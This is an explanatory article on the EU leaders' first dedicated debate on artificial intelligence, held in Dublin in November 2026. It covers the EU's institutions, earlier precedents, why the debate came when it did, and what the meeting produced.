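# The EU leaders' first summit debate on artificial intelligence (2026)

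## What a meeting of EU leaders can decide

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states met in Dublin and held their first debate devoted to artificial intelligence. Politico had reported the plan on 21 July, and the risk-analysis firm RANE summarised that report in *EU leaders to hold first dedicated AI debate by year end* (2026). According to RANE, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, wanted to hold the debate at one of the year's three remaining summits, in October, November or December, and the agenda was not yet settled. In Dublin the leaders discussed Europe's dependence on foreign technology, its competitiveness, AI safety and international rules for AI. Costa said afterwards that they would return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

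The possible results of such a debate are less obvious than they would be for a national cabinet. The leaders run 27 governments, but as a group they cannot pass a law, and at an informal meeting like the one in Dublin they do not normally adopt even a joint text.

### Who makes EU law

EU leaders meet as the European Council. Its members are the 27 heads of state or government (a president for France or Cyprus, a prime minister or chancellor for most of the others), its own president, and the president of the European Commission. Under the Treaty on European Union, the European Council sets the Union's general direction and priorities but has no legislative function.

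The Council of the European Union is a different body with a similar name. It brings together ministers from the same 27 governments according to the subject, such as finance ministers for finance, and it does pass laws. Its presidency rotates among the member states every six months. Cyprus held it in the first half of 2026 and Ireland in the second, which is why the November meeting took place in Dublin.

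The Commission, the EU's executive, normally drafts the proposal for an EU law. The European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members, and the Council of the EU then amend the draft and must agree on the same text. EU documents call these two institutions "the co-legislators". The Commission and national authorities then enforce the law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, was made this way.

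The conclusions that the European Council (2026) adopted on 19 March 2026 show how EU institutions and national governments divide the work. The leaders wanted an optional EU-wide regime of company law, so that a start-up could grow across borders without dealing with 27 national systems. They left the legislation to Parliament and the Council of the EU, asking them to agree on it by the end of 2026, based on a proposal the Commission had made the day before. They also asked the Commission to enforce existing single market rules and national governments not to add requirements to EU law.

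Most of the leaders' decisions are requests to others. These requests carry weight because the ministers in the Council of the EU work for the leaders, and because the Commission president attended the meeting. Some decisions, such as appointments, have direct legal effect. In March, for example, the leaders appointed Boris Vujčić vice-president of the European Central Bank for eight years (European Council, 2026). The leaders have no comparable power over AI. Changing the AI Act or putting EU money into data centres requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the legislators.

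### Consensus, and the president's part in it

Conclusions are the written result of a formal meeting. The leaders adopt them by consensus, so a single determined objector can keep a passage out. To get around this on Ukraine, the leaders have put their position in a separate text. They did so for the sixth meeting in a row on 19 March 2026, according to *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 19 March 2026*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Drachenberg, Papunen and Worum, 2026). Hungary and Slovakia refused to endorse that text. The conclusions themselves contain one sentence on Ukraine, recording that 25 heads of state or government firmly supported the separate text.

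Even after EU leaders agree on something, it can take months to become law. In December 2025 the European Council agreed on a loan of €90 billion to Ukraine. The loan required an amendment to the EU's long-term budget, the seven-year plan (officially the Multiannual Financial Framework) that fixes how much the Union may spend and on what. Such an amendment needs unanimity. *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 23-24 April 2026* (Papunen and Zamponi, 2026) reports that Hungary and Slovakia withheld their consent until Russian oil again reached them through the Druzhba pipeline. Final approval came in April, four months after the leaders had agreed. The case matters for AI because much of the money that leaders discussed in Dublin would have to come from the next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, which they are still negotiating.

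The president of the European Council has no vote, but calls and chairs the meetings, proposes their topics, and works out beforehand what the 27 leaders might accept. Costa, a former prime minister of Portugal, took over the post in December 2024. Eunews (2025) reported that he planned to tour the capitals in late summer 2025 to collect the leaders' views before the autumn meetings. A few days before each meeting, he sends an invitation letter with the topics. He announced those for Dublin on 3 November, and The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) quotes his summary: how the EU could strengthen its "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on governing AI.

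Leaders may also receive a steering note, a short paper that frames the questions before a discussion. The note is not binding, but it strongly influences what leaders discuss. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reports that the Dublin note started from the fact that companies based outside Europe supply computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. In this debate, "compute" means the processing power, from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within a year.

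### Formal and informal meetings

The leaders' regular formal meetings take place in Brussels. They fall in March, June, October and December, according to Agence Europe's *António Costa plans extraordinary European summit in late November* (2026). The president can add special meetings. At a formal meeting, the leaders adopt an agenda, work through it, and adopt conclusions. The agenda is usually crowded. In March 2026 it included Ukraine, the Middle East, energy prices, migration and pollution in the Dniester river, and the leaders dropped the long-term budget because they had no time for it.

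Informal meetings cover fewer topics and usually produce no conclusions. The country that holds the rotating presidency customarily hosts one, so there are two a year; the spring 2026 meeting was in Cyprus. Costa has added a yearly retreat on a single theme. He had wanted periodic informal meetings on broad strategic topics since shortly before he took office, according to *European Council President convenes EU leaders for informal meeting in February*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Politico story. For the Dublin meeting, the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* described the format's purpose as "open political discussion and strategic reflection".

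The three months in Politico's report therefore stood for rather different outcomes.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Kind of meeting | What it could produce on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 October | Brussels | Formal | Conclusions with requests and deadlines, if AI found room on the agenda |
| 13 November | Dublin | Informal | A long discussion, and the president's own account of it |
| 17 December | Brussels | Formal | Conclusions, with the autumn's discussions to draw on |

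The October summit would have been the quickest way to a written mandate. But in *European Council of 15-16 October 2026*, Costa (2026) invited the leaders to discuss competitiveness, Ukraine, the long-term budget, the Middle East, defence and security, migration, and enlargement and reforms. AI could have come up under competitiveness, but it was not a separate item, and alongside seven others it would have had little time. In Dublin it shared the day only with Ukraine, though the leaders issued no negotiated text. The Council of the EU's *Comunicados de prensa y declaraciones* (2026), the Spanish version of the official list of press releases, gives Costa's press conference statement as the item presenting the main results of the Dublin discussions. A chair's statement can report broad agreement, but no government has negotiated its wording and no minister has to work from it.

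The fourth meeting was a special, formal European Council, which Costa called for 26 and 27 November in the hope of a deal on the long-term budget. In March, Drachenberg and colleagues expected the budget to be its only topic, but by November the European Council (2026) had added financing for Ukraine and the renewal of the European Central Bank's leadership.

### Other gatherings with similar names

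Journalists use "summit" for any meeting of the European Council, formal or not, and The Brussels Times billed the November meeting as an "AI summit". This invites confusion with the International AI Summit, which Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment held on 14 October at the RDS, an events venue in Dublin. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, in *International AI Summit*, describes that event as a conference for people from government, regulation, industry and research on using AI to improve Europe's competitiveness. Speakers at such a conference can present their work and try to persuade one another, but they have no mandate to instruct the Commission or anyone else.

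That conference opened the European AI Innovation Month, a four-week programme run jointly by the Commission and the Irish presidency. The programme closed on 17 November with the European Apply AI Summit in Brussels, four days after the leaders met. According to the European Commission's *European AI Innovation Month*, the Commission's AI Office organised the summit, which was about the use of AI in particular sectors, including public services. The summit is named after the Apply AI Strategy, a Commission plan of October 2025 to get European organisations to use more AI.

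A separate series of AI summits brings together governments, companies and researchers from around the world. The first was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the AI Impact Summit was held in India in February 2026. The EU takes part in the series but does not run it.

### The precedent: competitiveness, February to March 2026

The closest precedent for what an informal debate can lead to is the EU leaders' retreat on 12 February 2026 at Alden Biesen, a castle in eastern Belgium. In October 2025 nineteen leaders had written to ask for a meeting on the EU's weak economy. In his invitation to all 27, *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, Costa (2026) said he wanted to give competitiveness the same "political impulse" that a retreat had given defence a year before.

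Papunen and Worum (2026), in *Outcome of the 12 February 2026 EU leaders' competitiveness retreat*, note that "as usual" the leaders adopted no formal conclusions. They did reach a rough consensus on seven points. The hardest of these was probably "European preference", the idea of favouring European suppliers. France was for it, the Nordic and Baltic countries thought it harmful, and Germany and Italy wanted something looser. The leaders settled on a preference for selected strategic sectors, applied in "a proportionate and targeted way", and Costa said he had heard leaders mention AI as one of them. They made no progress on joint borrowing to pay for strategic investment, which France had again proposed and Germany did not support.

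Five weeks later, on 19 March, the formal meeting turned much of this into text.

| Subject | Retreat, 12 February | Conclusions, 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler EU rules | Unanimous agreement to press on | Parliament and the Council of the EU to agree all pending packages before the end of 2026, the one on AI by July |
| Company law | Support for an optional EU-wide regime | The two legislators to agree it by the end of 2026 |
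| European preference | Consensus on a targeted version | The two legislators to agree an Industrial Accelerator Act by the end of 2026 |
| Energy prices | Agreement that short-term measures were necessary | The Commission to present temporary measures without delay, and to review the carbon market by July |
| Capital markets | First phase to be complete by June 2026 | Negotiations to finish by the end of 2026 |

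Reuters reported that the leaders had never before set deadlines for a series of single-market measures. The March conclusions kept the compromise on European preference almost word for word, including the phrase "targeted and proportionate". The date for capital markets slipped by about half a year after the February meeting at the castle, though no February document had recorded the earlier date. The March passage on mobilising investment leaves out joint borrowing.

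The process continued after the leaders agreed their conclusions. The Commission had promised a detailed roadmap for the March meeting, but it was not ready in time. The presidents of the Parliament and the Commission, and the president of Cyprus for the Council of the EU, signed it on 24 April, on the sidelines of the informal meeting in Cyprus. Some members of the Parliament were unhappy that they had seen the draft only a week earlier. Their president, Roberta Metsola, said they "are not, and will never be, a rubber stamp". The Parliament is the only institution in this process whose members do not answer to the leaders, which supports her point. The package on AI rules became law in 2026 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act.

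Defence followed the same pattern in 2025. The leaders held their retreat on 3 February, and Costa, in *Invitation letter by President António Costa*, then called a special formal meeting for 6 March "with a view to taking first decisions". In both years the leaders took between four and five weeks to move from discussion to an agreed text. The same interval after Dublin would fall almost exactly on the formal meeting of 17 December. However, Costa announced that the leaders would return to AI on 5 February 2027, at Alden Biesen.

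## Why AI reached the leaders in 2026, and in what sense the debate was a first

Costa met Philippe Aghion, a French economist who studies innovation and growth, on 2 July 2026 and said afterwards that he would propose AI as a topic for one of the next European Council meetings. Politico reported on 21 July that AI would get its own debate. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект уперше стане окремою темою саміту лідерів ЄС* (2026), in Ukrainian, is the fullest summary of Politico's story. The debate could still take place at either of two formal summits or at the informal meeting in Dublin, so it was not yet clear whether the leaders would negotiate a text on AI or only discuss it.

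### From a question of rules to a question of security

EU leaders had spoken about AI before, mostly about loosening the rules. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was one of the first to call for a pause in a key part of the AI Act. The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, complained in a book that Europe over-regulated AI. Ministers, the Commission and the Parliament handle such rules day to day, and the leaders could largely leave the work to them.

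By July 2026, Politico wrote, AI had become a question of regulation and also of "national security and geopolitical influence", a phrase that Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI* (2026) quotes. This changes who has to deal with AI in the EU, because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. The Commission can propose a law on AI products, but authority over intelligence services lies with the 27 national governments, whose heads meet in the European Council. On geopolitical influence, Xi Jinping and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had both said that month who should lead on AI rules, and neither had named Europe.

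According to Politico, the arrival of AI models that can find and exploit software flaws triggered the debate. Such a flaw, or vulnerability, lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never allowed, such as reveal a list of passwords. To find one, a skilled person usually had to read the code, guess where it might break and test the guess, sometimes repeating this for weeks. The attacker then had to write a second program, an "exploit", to gain access through the flaw. A capable model can do much of this work by itself, and its operator can run many copies at once. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws in their own code, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and a hospital may take months to do so.

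The American company Anthropic launched its Mythos AI model in April 2026. Member states and other EU institutions then pressed the Commission for a strategy on the risks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. On 19 May, the main political groups in the European Parliament warned against depending on foreign companies for models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026) reports. Four groups, from the centre-right European People's Party to The Left, called for a dedicated European strategy.

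The Commission adopted an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, the plan's nine measures cover evaluating models, gaining access to the most advanced ones and managing vulnerabilities. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said no new legislation would come with the plan.

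European officials feared what these models could do, but they also wanted European defenders to have them, since a defender with a weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker with a stronger one finds. That access was in doubt because in June Washington had cut off all foreign countries from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026).

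In EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets warned of tools that quickly discover and exploit vulnerabilities, including those in infrastructure that many firms share. If hundreds of banks rely on one payment service, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to disrupt them all. The statement dates from 31 July, ten days after the Politico story, so it cannot have prompted Costa's plan, but it shows that the concern had spread beyond computer-security specialists.

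It is less clear how much the security scare influenced Costa himself. After meeting Aghion, he spoke of ethics, digital sovereignty and Europe's social model. In mid-July he met European experts including Audrey Herblin-Stoop, a leading lobbyist for the French AI developer Mistral, and afterwards spoke of sovereignty, investment and training. None of his remarks reported by InternetUA mentions software flaws. In his November invitation, according to The Brussels Times, he gave "the rapid pace of AI development" as a reason for the debate. Politico's explanation fits the order of events, but in public Costa presented the debate as mainly about Europe's economic and technological position.

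### Who had asked for a summit

In late June, dozens of members of the European Parliament wrote to Costa and urged him to call a special summit on AI as soon as possible. They described AI as the most significant structural transformation of the age and wanted the leaders to discuss innovation, security and ethics, along with AI's social, environmental and geopolitical effects. The leaders debated AI at an informal meeting already in the calendar instead of a special summit, and the environment was not among the subjects Costa announced.

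Volt, a party that campaigns across the EU under one name, claimed some of the credit for the debate. Volt Europa's *Monthly Board Update* lists the story of 21 July as "Europe's 27 leaders to take on AI - finally". It adds that Reinier van Lanschot, who sits for Volt in the European Parliament, had met Costa a few weeks earlier and demanded an AI summit. "Seems we made the right call at the right time", the party's board wrote. The meeting came before the announcement, but Costa was hearing similar requests from several sides in those weeks, so Volt's influence is hard to judge. Van Lanschot also became the Parliament's rapporteur for the Cloud and AI Development Act, so he drafts its position on that bill. This role probably gives him more say over European AI policy than one conversation with Costa did.

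The Commission's own advisers also wanted the leaders involved. Its AI Office had gathered more than 100 experts in a forum on frontier AI, which first met in April, and it published their findings on 15 July. According to InternetUA, the experts pressed for a discussion at the highest political level and said their other recommendations required lasting attention at that level. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) does not mention a summit in its summary and says only that frontier AI had to become "a political priority, with the necessary capacity and structures". The experts also thought the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe.

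Some of these experts had a stake in the answer, since AI developers and investors benefit when governments prioritise their industry. But academics, think tanks and representatives of member states also took part, and the Parliament's letter had made much the same request without the experts. By mid-July, Costa would have found it harder to justify leaving AI off the autumn agenda than including it.

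### What kind of first it was

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) called the Dublin meeting the first in-depth discussion of AI among EU leaders. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) called it "their first AI discussion", which is too broad because the leaders had discussed and written about AI years before.

The claim holds if "first dedicated leaders' debate" means the first time the members of the European Council met as such with AI on the agenda as a subject in its own right. AI does not have to be the only subject, and in Dublin it was not. On the morning of the meeting, Euronews expected a dispute over Europe's envoy to the Ukraine peace talks to dominate the day.

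The earliest possible precedent is from autumn 2017. EU leaders met at a digital summit in Tallinn on 29 September, and the Estonian prime minister, Jüri Ratas, wrote up the results. The Austrian Parliament's copy lists AI, big data processing and blockchain as technologies that industry should adopt. Three weeks later the European Council (2017) adopted conclusions with a chapter on "Digital Europe", which lists nine things the EU needed. The eighth was "a sense of urgency to address emerging trends", with AI and blockchain as examples. The leaders asked the Commission for "a European approach to artificial intelligence by early 2018".

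AI was a small part of that meeting, where leaders also discussed migration, defence and Turkey. But the request had a deadline, and the Commission's work on a European approach eventually led to the AI Act of 2024.

The special meeting of 1 and 2 October 2020 came closer to a debate on AI itself. Its conclusions (European Council, 2020) begin with the COVID-19 pandemic and cover digital policy in the same chapter as the single market and industrial policy. According to Hansens, in *EU leaders endorse European Union's empowerment strategy*, the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited the importance of investing in industrial data and in AI focused on "the human factor". The leaders also asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems, a category that became central to the AI Act. AI had moved from an example to a policy with its own questions, but the leaders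 still discussed it as part of a debate on digital industry.

In October 2025 the leaders wrote five paragraphs under the heading "A sovereign digital transition", and only the last mentions AI. In it the European Council (2025) "takes note of the recent Commission initiatives on AI and quantum technology" and invites the Commission to "remain ambitious" in its coming proposals, including those on cloud and AI development. Taking note is about the least leaders can do, since it neither endorses the initiatives nor asks for changes. An earlier paragraph warns against "over-reliance on external suppliers", so the leaders were already worried about foreign technology in 2025, but they had not applied that worry specifically to AI models.

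AI was still a side issue at the leaders' retreat in February 2026. In his letter of invitation, Costa asked how to reduce dependencies in "critical raw materials and technology" and named digital among the sectors whose companies were too small. He did not mention AI, but it came up in the discussion of European preference. Papunen and Worum add that before the retreat Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had repeated his call for large joint investment in AI and other technologies. Kristen Michal, the Estonian prime minister, also wanted investment in AI and worried that Europe was lagging behind.

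A meeting outside the European Council is harder to dismiss as a precedent. In February 2025, 21 months before Dublin, Macron brought heads of state or government and company chiefs together at the Élysée Palace, alongside an international AI summit in Paris, according to a European Commission notice. The meeting was about AI, and in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, von der Leyen addressed her "fellow leaders" and thanked Macron for an opportunity "to coordinate among us, Europeans".

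The two events differ in their institutional setting. Macron called the Paris meeting as host of the summit, and its participants did not meet as the European Council, which can follow up a discussion with formal conclusions. Both events involved business, as Costa invited Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, to Dublin.

In 2017, 2020 and 2025 the leaders treated AI as part of a larger subject, whether emerging technology, industrial policy or digital sovereignty. Dublin was the first time they made AI the main subject and discussed competitiveness, sovereignty and international rules under it. This did not make the outcome stronger. The leaders' brief passage on AI in 2017 included a request to the Commission with a deadline, which an informal debate does not normally produce.

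### Whether it came too late

Politico observed that some would say the leaders had taken too long. Semafor poked fun at the wait until October, saying that "in typical European fashion" the leaders hardly meet in summer. The objection has some force, because the leaders had asked for a sense of urgency in 2017 and Mythos had been out for about seven months when they met in Dublin. They could have met sooner, since the president can call a special meeting, and members of the Parliament had asked for one in June.

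One explanation for the timing is that other crises had taken up the leaders' time. According to InternetUA, the US war with Iran overshadowed other subjects at their meetings in the first half of 2026. The war also helped push energy prices up the agenda, which in March was too full even for the long-term budget. ERA Portal Austria's *European Council 18 and 19 June 2026* (2026) lists ten topics for the June summit, including Ukraine, the budget, defence and illicit drugs, but not AI. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the leaders also dealt with an agreement between the United States and Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the situation in Gaza and the West Bank at that summit.

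This reply explains the delay in the spring better than the delay in the summer. It also depends on seeing AI as competing with security for the leaders' attention. If Politico was right that AI had become a matter of national security, it was one of the urgent subjects, and a full agenda was a weak reason to postpone it.

The case for preparation is stronger. Papunen and Worum report that before the February retreat, Germany, Italy and Belgium called a preparatory meeting that 19 countries attended, six northern countries published a joint paper, and von der Leyen wrote to the leaders. The compromise on European preference followed. The retreat took place about four months after 19 leaders had asked for it, and the wait from the Politico story to Dublin was slightly shorter. The leaders were therefore not slow to debate AI by the EU's own standards, so the objection must be that these standards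 are too slow for AI.

Politico supported that objection by citing a study from earlier in the year, which found that the complexity of the tasks AI models can do doubles every seven months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since published a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR measures the length of tasks rather than their complexity. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

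If the time horizon doubles every d months, a wait of t months multiplies it by 2^(t/d). From 21 July to 13 November is 115 days, or about 3.8 months. At METR's rate, that is 1.05 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by about 2.1. The table shows the same calculation for the other dates.

| Waiting from 21 July 2026 until | Days | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
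|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October, formal summit | 86 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 13 November, Dublin | 115 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 17 December, formal summit | 149 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 5 February 2027, return to AI | 199 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |

Choosing Dublin over the October summit made little difference, because it delayed the debate by only 29 days. In that time, AI models' time horizon (the length of tasks they can manage) would grow by about 10 per cent at the slower rate and 20 per cent at the faster one. The wait until February matters more because, if METR's rate holds, the models that leaders discuss then will manage tasks 3.5 times as long as July's models could.

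METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that can handle software jobs twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to a hospital or twice as dangerous. A 50% success rate is also far too low for much real work. The trend may speed up or slow down, and the result depends heavily on which of the two doubling times is used. The figures also do not show whether Europe is falling further behind, since every number in the table would be the same if European models improved at the same pace as American ones.

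The table shows how much AI grew during the wait, but not how much harm the delay did, which depends on what the leaders would have decided earlier. A data centre takes years to build, so deciding four months late mostly means the centre opens four months late. Delaying an emergency plan for attacks on software does more harm, because the attacks may come before the plan is ready. Some emergency work, such as the Commission's July plan, went ahead without the leaders.

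The experts' estimate of one to two years is probably a better yardstick than the doubling time for decisions about Europe's place in the industry, although it is only a judgement. If that period is counted from July, when they published their findings, the Dublin meeting came four months into it and the February meeting will come seven months into it. Seven months is more than half of one year and just over a quarter of two.

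## The Dublin meeting of 13 November 2026

The leaders' last meeting before Dublin was the formal summit of 15 and 16 October in Brussels. The European Council's agenda (2026) has no item on AI. Competitiveness came first, a place Ukraine had held since the start of the war, according to EPRS's *Outlook for the European Council meeting of 15‑16 October 2026* (2026). Thirteen governments had just written to ask for simpler EU rules. Under the same heading, EPRS mentioned several recent hacks of private companies and government services and linked to a TechCrunch list of incidents in which AI had hacked companies, so a leader who wanted to raise AI could have done so there.

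Energy took up the time instead. Newpost's *21 πράγματα που μάθαμε από τη Σύνοδο Κορυφής της ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek version of Politico's review of the summit, reports that leaders argued for three hours on the first morning over whether to delay the second phase of the EU's carbon pricing. Italy, Greece, Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia wanted a delay, and most of the others refused. Lunch started late and Costa cancelled that evening's press conference. Three diplomats told Politico that some leaders were angry with Costa about how he handled the talks. On the long-term budget, most leaders repeated positions they had held for months. A separate debate on AI would have had to compete with both subjects for time.

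### The invitation and the steering note

Costa sent his invitation on 3 November. In the letter, which The Brussels Times quotes, he wrote that "a first dedicated discussion at leaders' level is now necessary". He wanted leaders to talk about the opportunities AI offered and its "transformative impact on our economies and societies".

He announced the same day that the debate would aim to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and sovereignty in AI and to contribute to international cooperation on governing AI. Sovereignty here means being able to obtain, run and govern important AI without permission from a foreign company or government.

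The first two aims can conflict. A European manufacturer that wants to catch up with its rivals this year will probably buy the best model available, which is likely to be American, and each such purchase makes Europe a little more dependent. Governments could gain some independence by steering the manufacturer towards a weaker European model, but the manufacturer would then be less competitive. Costa did not rank the aims, but his wording treated the third differently. The EU was to "strengthen" its own position but only "contribute to" international rules, which it cannot write alone.

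The steering note gave more detail on the first two. It covered Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers and European investors' reluctance to make some of the large, risky investments that foreign investors often make, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center of Sovereignty* (2026). According to the note, the next long-term budget could play a decisive role, partly through a new European Competitiveness Fund. The note also linked European capacity to new infrastructure and affordable clean energy.

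This reasoning left the leaders with the practical questions of which parts of the supply chain Europe should provide for itself and who should pay. A leader who prepared from these points would have arrived thinking mainly about money and equipment. Stanciuc (2026) likewise called the agenda "competitiveness first" in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, a preview from the morning of the meeting.

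### The day and the guests

Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, hosted the meeting at the Convention Centre Dublin, and Costa chaired it. About 50 leaders had met in the same building the day before for the European Political Community, a forum that also includes Britain, Ukraine and other countries outside the EU. Martin called that summit the biggest gathering of international leaders Ireland had ever hosted. *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 Irish police officers worked over the two days.

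Costa had invited two outside speakers, and Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) lists their topics. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, was to discuss Europe's position in global AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics and helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, was to join the talks on safety, cybersecurity, employment and AI's wider effects on society.

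The division also suggests that Costa wanted the leaders to hear from experts on both how to build more AI and what could go wrong, though he did not explain his choice in the passages of his letter that reporters quoted. Mistral is widely considered Europe's leading developer of AI models, although its technology lags behind that of American and Chinese competitors, as Hürriyet Daily News noted. Mensch could tell the leaders from experience what a European developer lacks. Stanciuc called him the "standard-bearer" for European AI sovereignty and Hinton "the field's most prominent worrier".

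Mensch, however, runs Mistral, which would gain from most of the policies under discussion, including cheaper computing power, public contracts reserved for European suppliers and more European venture capital. This does not make his account wrong, and ministers often consult interested companies. But a carmaker or a hospital that buys AI might have told the leaders that it cared more about price and quality than about where the developer was based. There was also no guest from a trade union or an employers' federation, although employment was on the programme. Hinton is an expert on how AI systems learn but has no comparable expertise in labour markets.

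### Ukraine

Costa's announcement of 3 November mentioned only AI, but by the day of the meeting the European Council's page, *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026), listed the subjects as "AI and support for Ukraine". According to Stanciuc, the change came about because the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, who had just met Vladimir Putin in Moscow, flew to Dublin to see Volodymyr Zelensky, who was there for the wider European summit. Zelensky described recent talks in Abu Dhabi as "serious, not empty" and wanted European countries to have a regular place in negotiations that affected their security.

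That raised the question of who would sit in that place. Euronews predicted that this row would dominate the day, but it published the prediction before the leaders met, so the article shows what diplomats were worried about rather than how the leaders spent their time. By early afternoon in Dublin, Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) reported that the AI discussion with Mensch and Hinton had taken place. Costa announced the result on Ukraine that afternoon. The AI debate evidently went ahead with both guests, though it shared the leaders' day and most of the next morning's headlines with other topics.

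Costa said Europe's negotiating team would consist of two EU institutions and five countries: Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. He wanted Europe to speak with "one clear and united voice", according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). EUobserver, which Zhao and colleagues cite, noted that the decision largely formalised an existing arrangement and left open whether Europe should have a single envoy.

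Costa said the leaders had agreed on the team, but the line-up was a proposal in the Council's own account, according to EconoTimes. One likely reason is that the United States was mediating the talks, so the Europeans could choose whom to send but could not decide on their own admission. Britain is also not an EU member, so the 27 could not have appointed it by themselves.

### What came out on AI

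The leaders took no binding decision on AI and made no new financing commitments. As is usual at informal meetings, they adopted no joint text. The record consists of the Council's summary of the discussion and what individual participants told the press afterwards.

According to the summary, the leaders discussed how to get companies and public administrations to use AI more widely and how to reduce critical dependencies. They also discussed investment, infrastructure, energy, safety, security and public trust, as well as AI's effects on fundamental rights, children's rights, democratic processes, labour markets and the concentration of markets in a few companies. With 27 leaders and two guests covering a dozen subjects in part of one day, they cannot have discussed any of them in much depth.

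Costa concluded from the discussion that Europe had to adopt AI faster, reduce its critical dependencies and mobilise more public and private money. He thought it could become "a leading and sovereign player in key areas of the AI value chain", which runs from chips and energy to finished models. He did not name those areas in that remark, but the phrase implies that Europe will go on buying the rest from others. EconoTimes observed that the published account of the meeting did not set out how governments and private investors would share the cost.

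Von der Leyen described the Commission's plan for seven AI gigafactories, very large computing centres part-funded by the EU, and promised an ambitious financing proposal "at the next meeting". It is unclear which meeting she meant. The leaders' next meeting was the special summit of 26 and 27 November, where they were to discuss the long-term budget, and their next debate on AI was over two months later.

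Participants announced several further steps, and these differ a good deal in what they can achieve.

| Date | Event | Who announced it | Its bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 November 2026 | Special European Council | Costa | The long-term budget, including the proposed fund that could pay for AI; AI was not an item of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | "Tech Creators" meeting in Paris | Emmanuel Macron, as joint host with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten | Cooperation among European technology leaders; no power to decide for the EU |
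| 5 February 2027 | Leaders' meeting at Alden Biesen | Costa | A second discussion of AI |
| 2027 | Social Summit | Costa | AI's effects on society as a central theme |

The November summit was the only event in the table at which the leaders could commit EU money, and it was about the whole budget. Macron did not wait for the other 25 leaders. In a post on X, he called for more investment and faster decisions, and said that European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. Two governments can organise a meeting of companies in under three weeks, and the companies need no EU law to buy from or invest in one another. But the two governments cannot change EU budget lines or procurement rules this way.

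The gap before the next debate is 12 weeks, longer than the four to five weeks between Costa's earlier retreats and the formal texts that followed. If the leaders keep the informal format of the 2026 retreat, they will discuss AI a second time without adopting conclusions. The next regular occasion for a text devoted to AI would then be the formal meeting in March 2027, about four months after Dublin.

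### Jobs, democracy and the social model

Costa returned to AI sooner than that, in a speech in Brussels in early December. The event marked Peter Ludlow's handover to Jim Cloos as author at EuroComment, which publishes briefings on European Council meetings. Ludlow had covered the meetings for 26 years. The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026) reports that Costa named three main responsibilities of EU leaders: security and enlargement, economic strength, and steering technological change. "AI will redefine Europe's social model," he said. He warned of its implications for jobs and democracy and called for a humane approach to adopting it.

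The term "European social model" has no exact legal definition. It usually means a market economy combined with public pensions and health care, protection against unfair dismissal, and wage bargaining between unions and employers. The systems differ from country to country, but most depend heavily on paid work, because the contributions that employers and employees pay on wages finance a large part of pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefit.

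AI could therefore strain the model. If a company replaces some of its staff with AI, the contributions on their wages stop, and some of those people start to claim benefits. The company may earn more, but a system financed from wages does not automatically receive a share of its profit. A government could raise taxes on profits to close the gap, though companies can move profits between countries more easily than workers can relocate.

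AI could also increase contributions without any change in the law, if employees produce more with it and their wages rise. In countries where the working-age population is shrinking, AI might do work that employers cannot find staff for. Whether AI raises or lowers contributions overall depends on how companies use it and how much of the gain they pass on in wages.

Zhao and colleagues cite the Financial Times as finding that Europe's productivity gains from AI remained modest, which suggests that companies have not replaced staff on a large scale. If they had done so while producing as much as before, output per worker or per hour should have risen noticeably. This is weak comfort, because modest gains also mean that most of the benefits have not arrived, and such statistics lag behind events.

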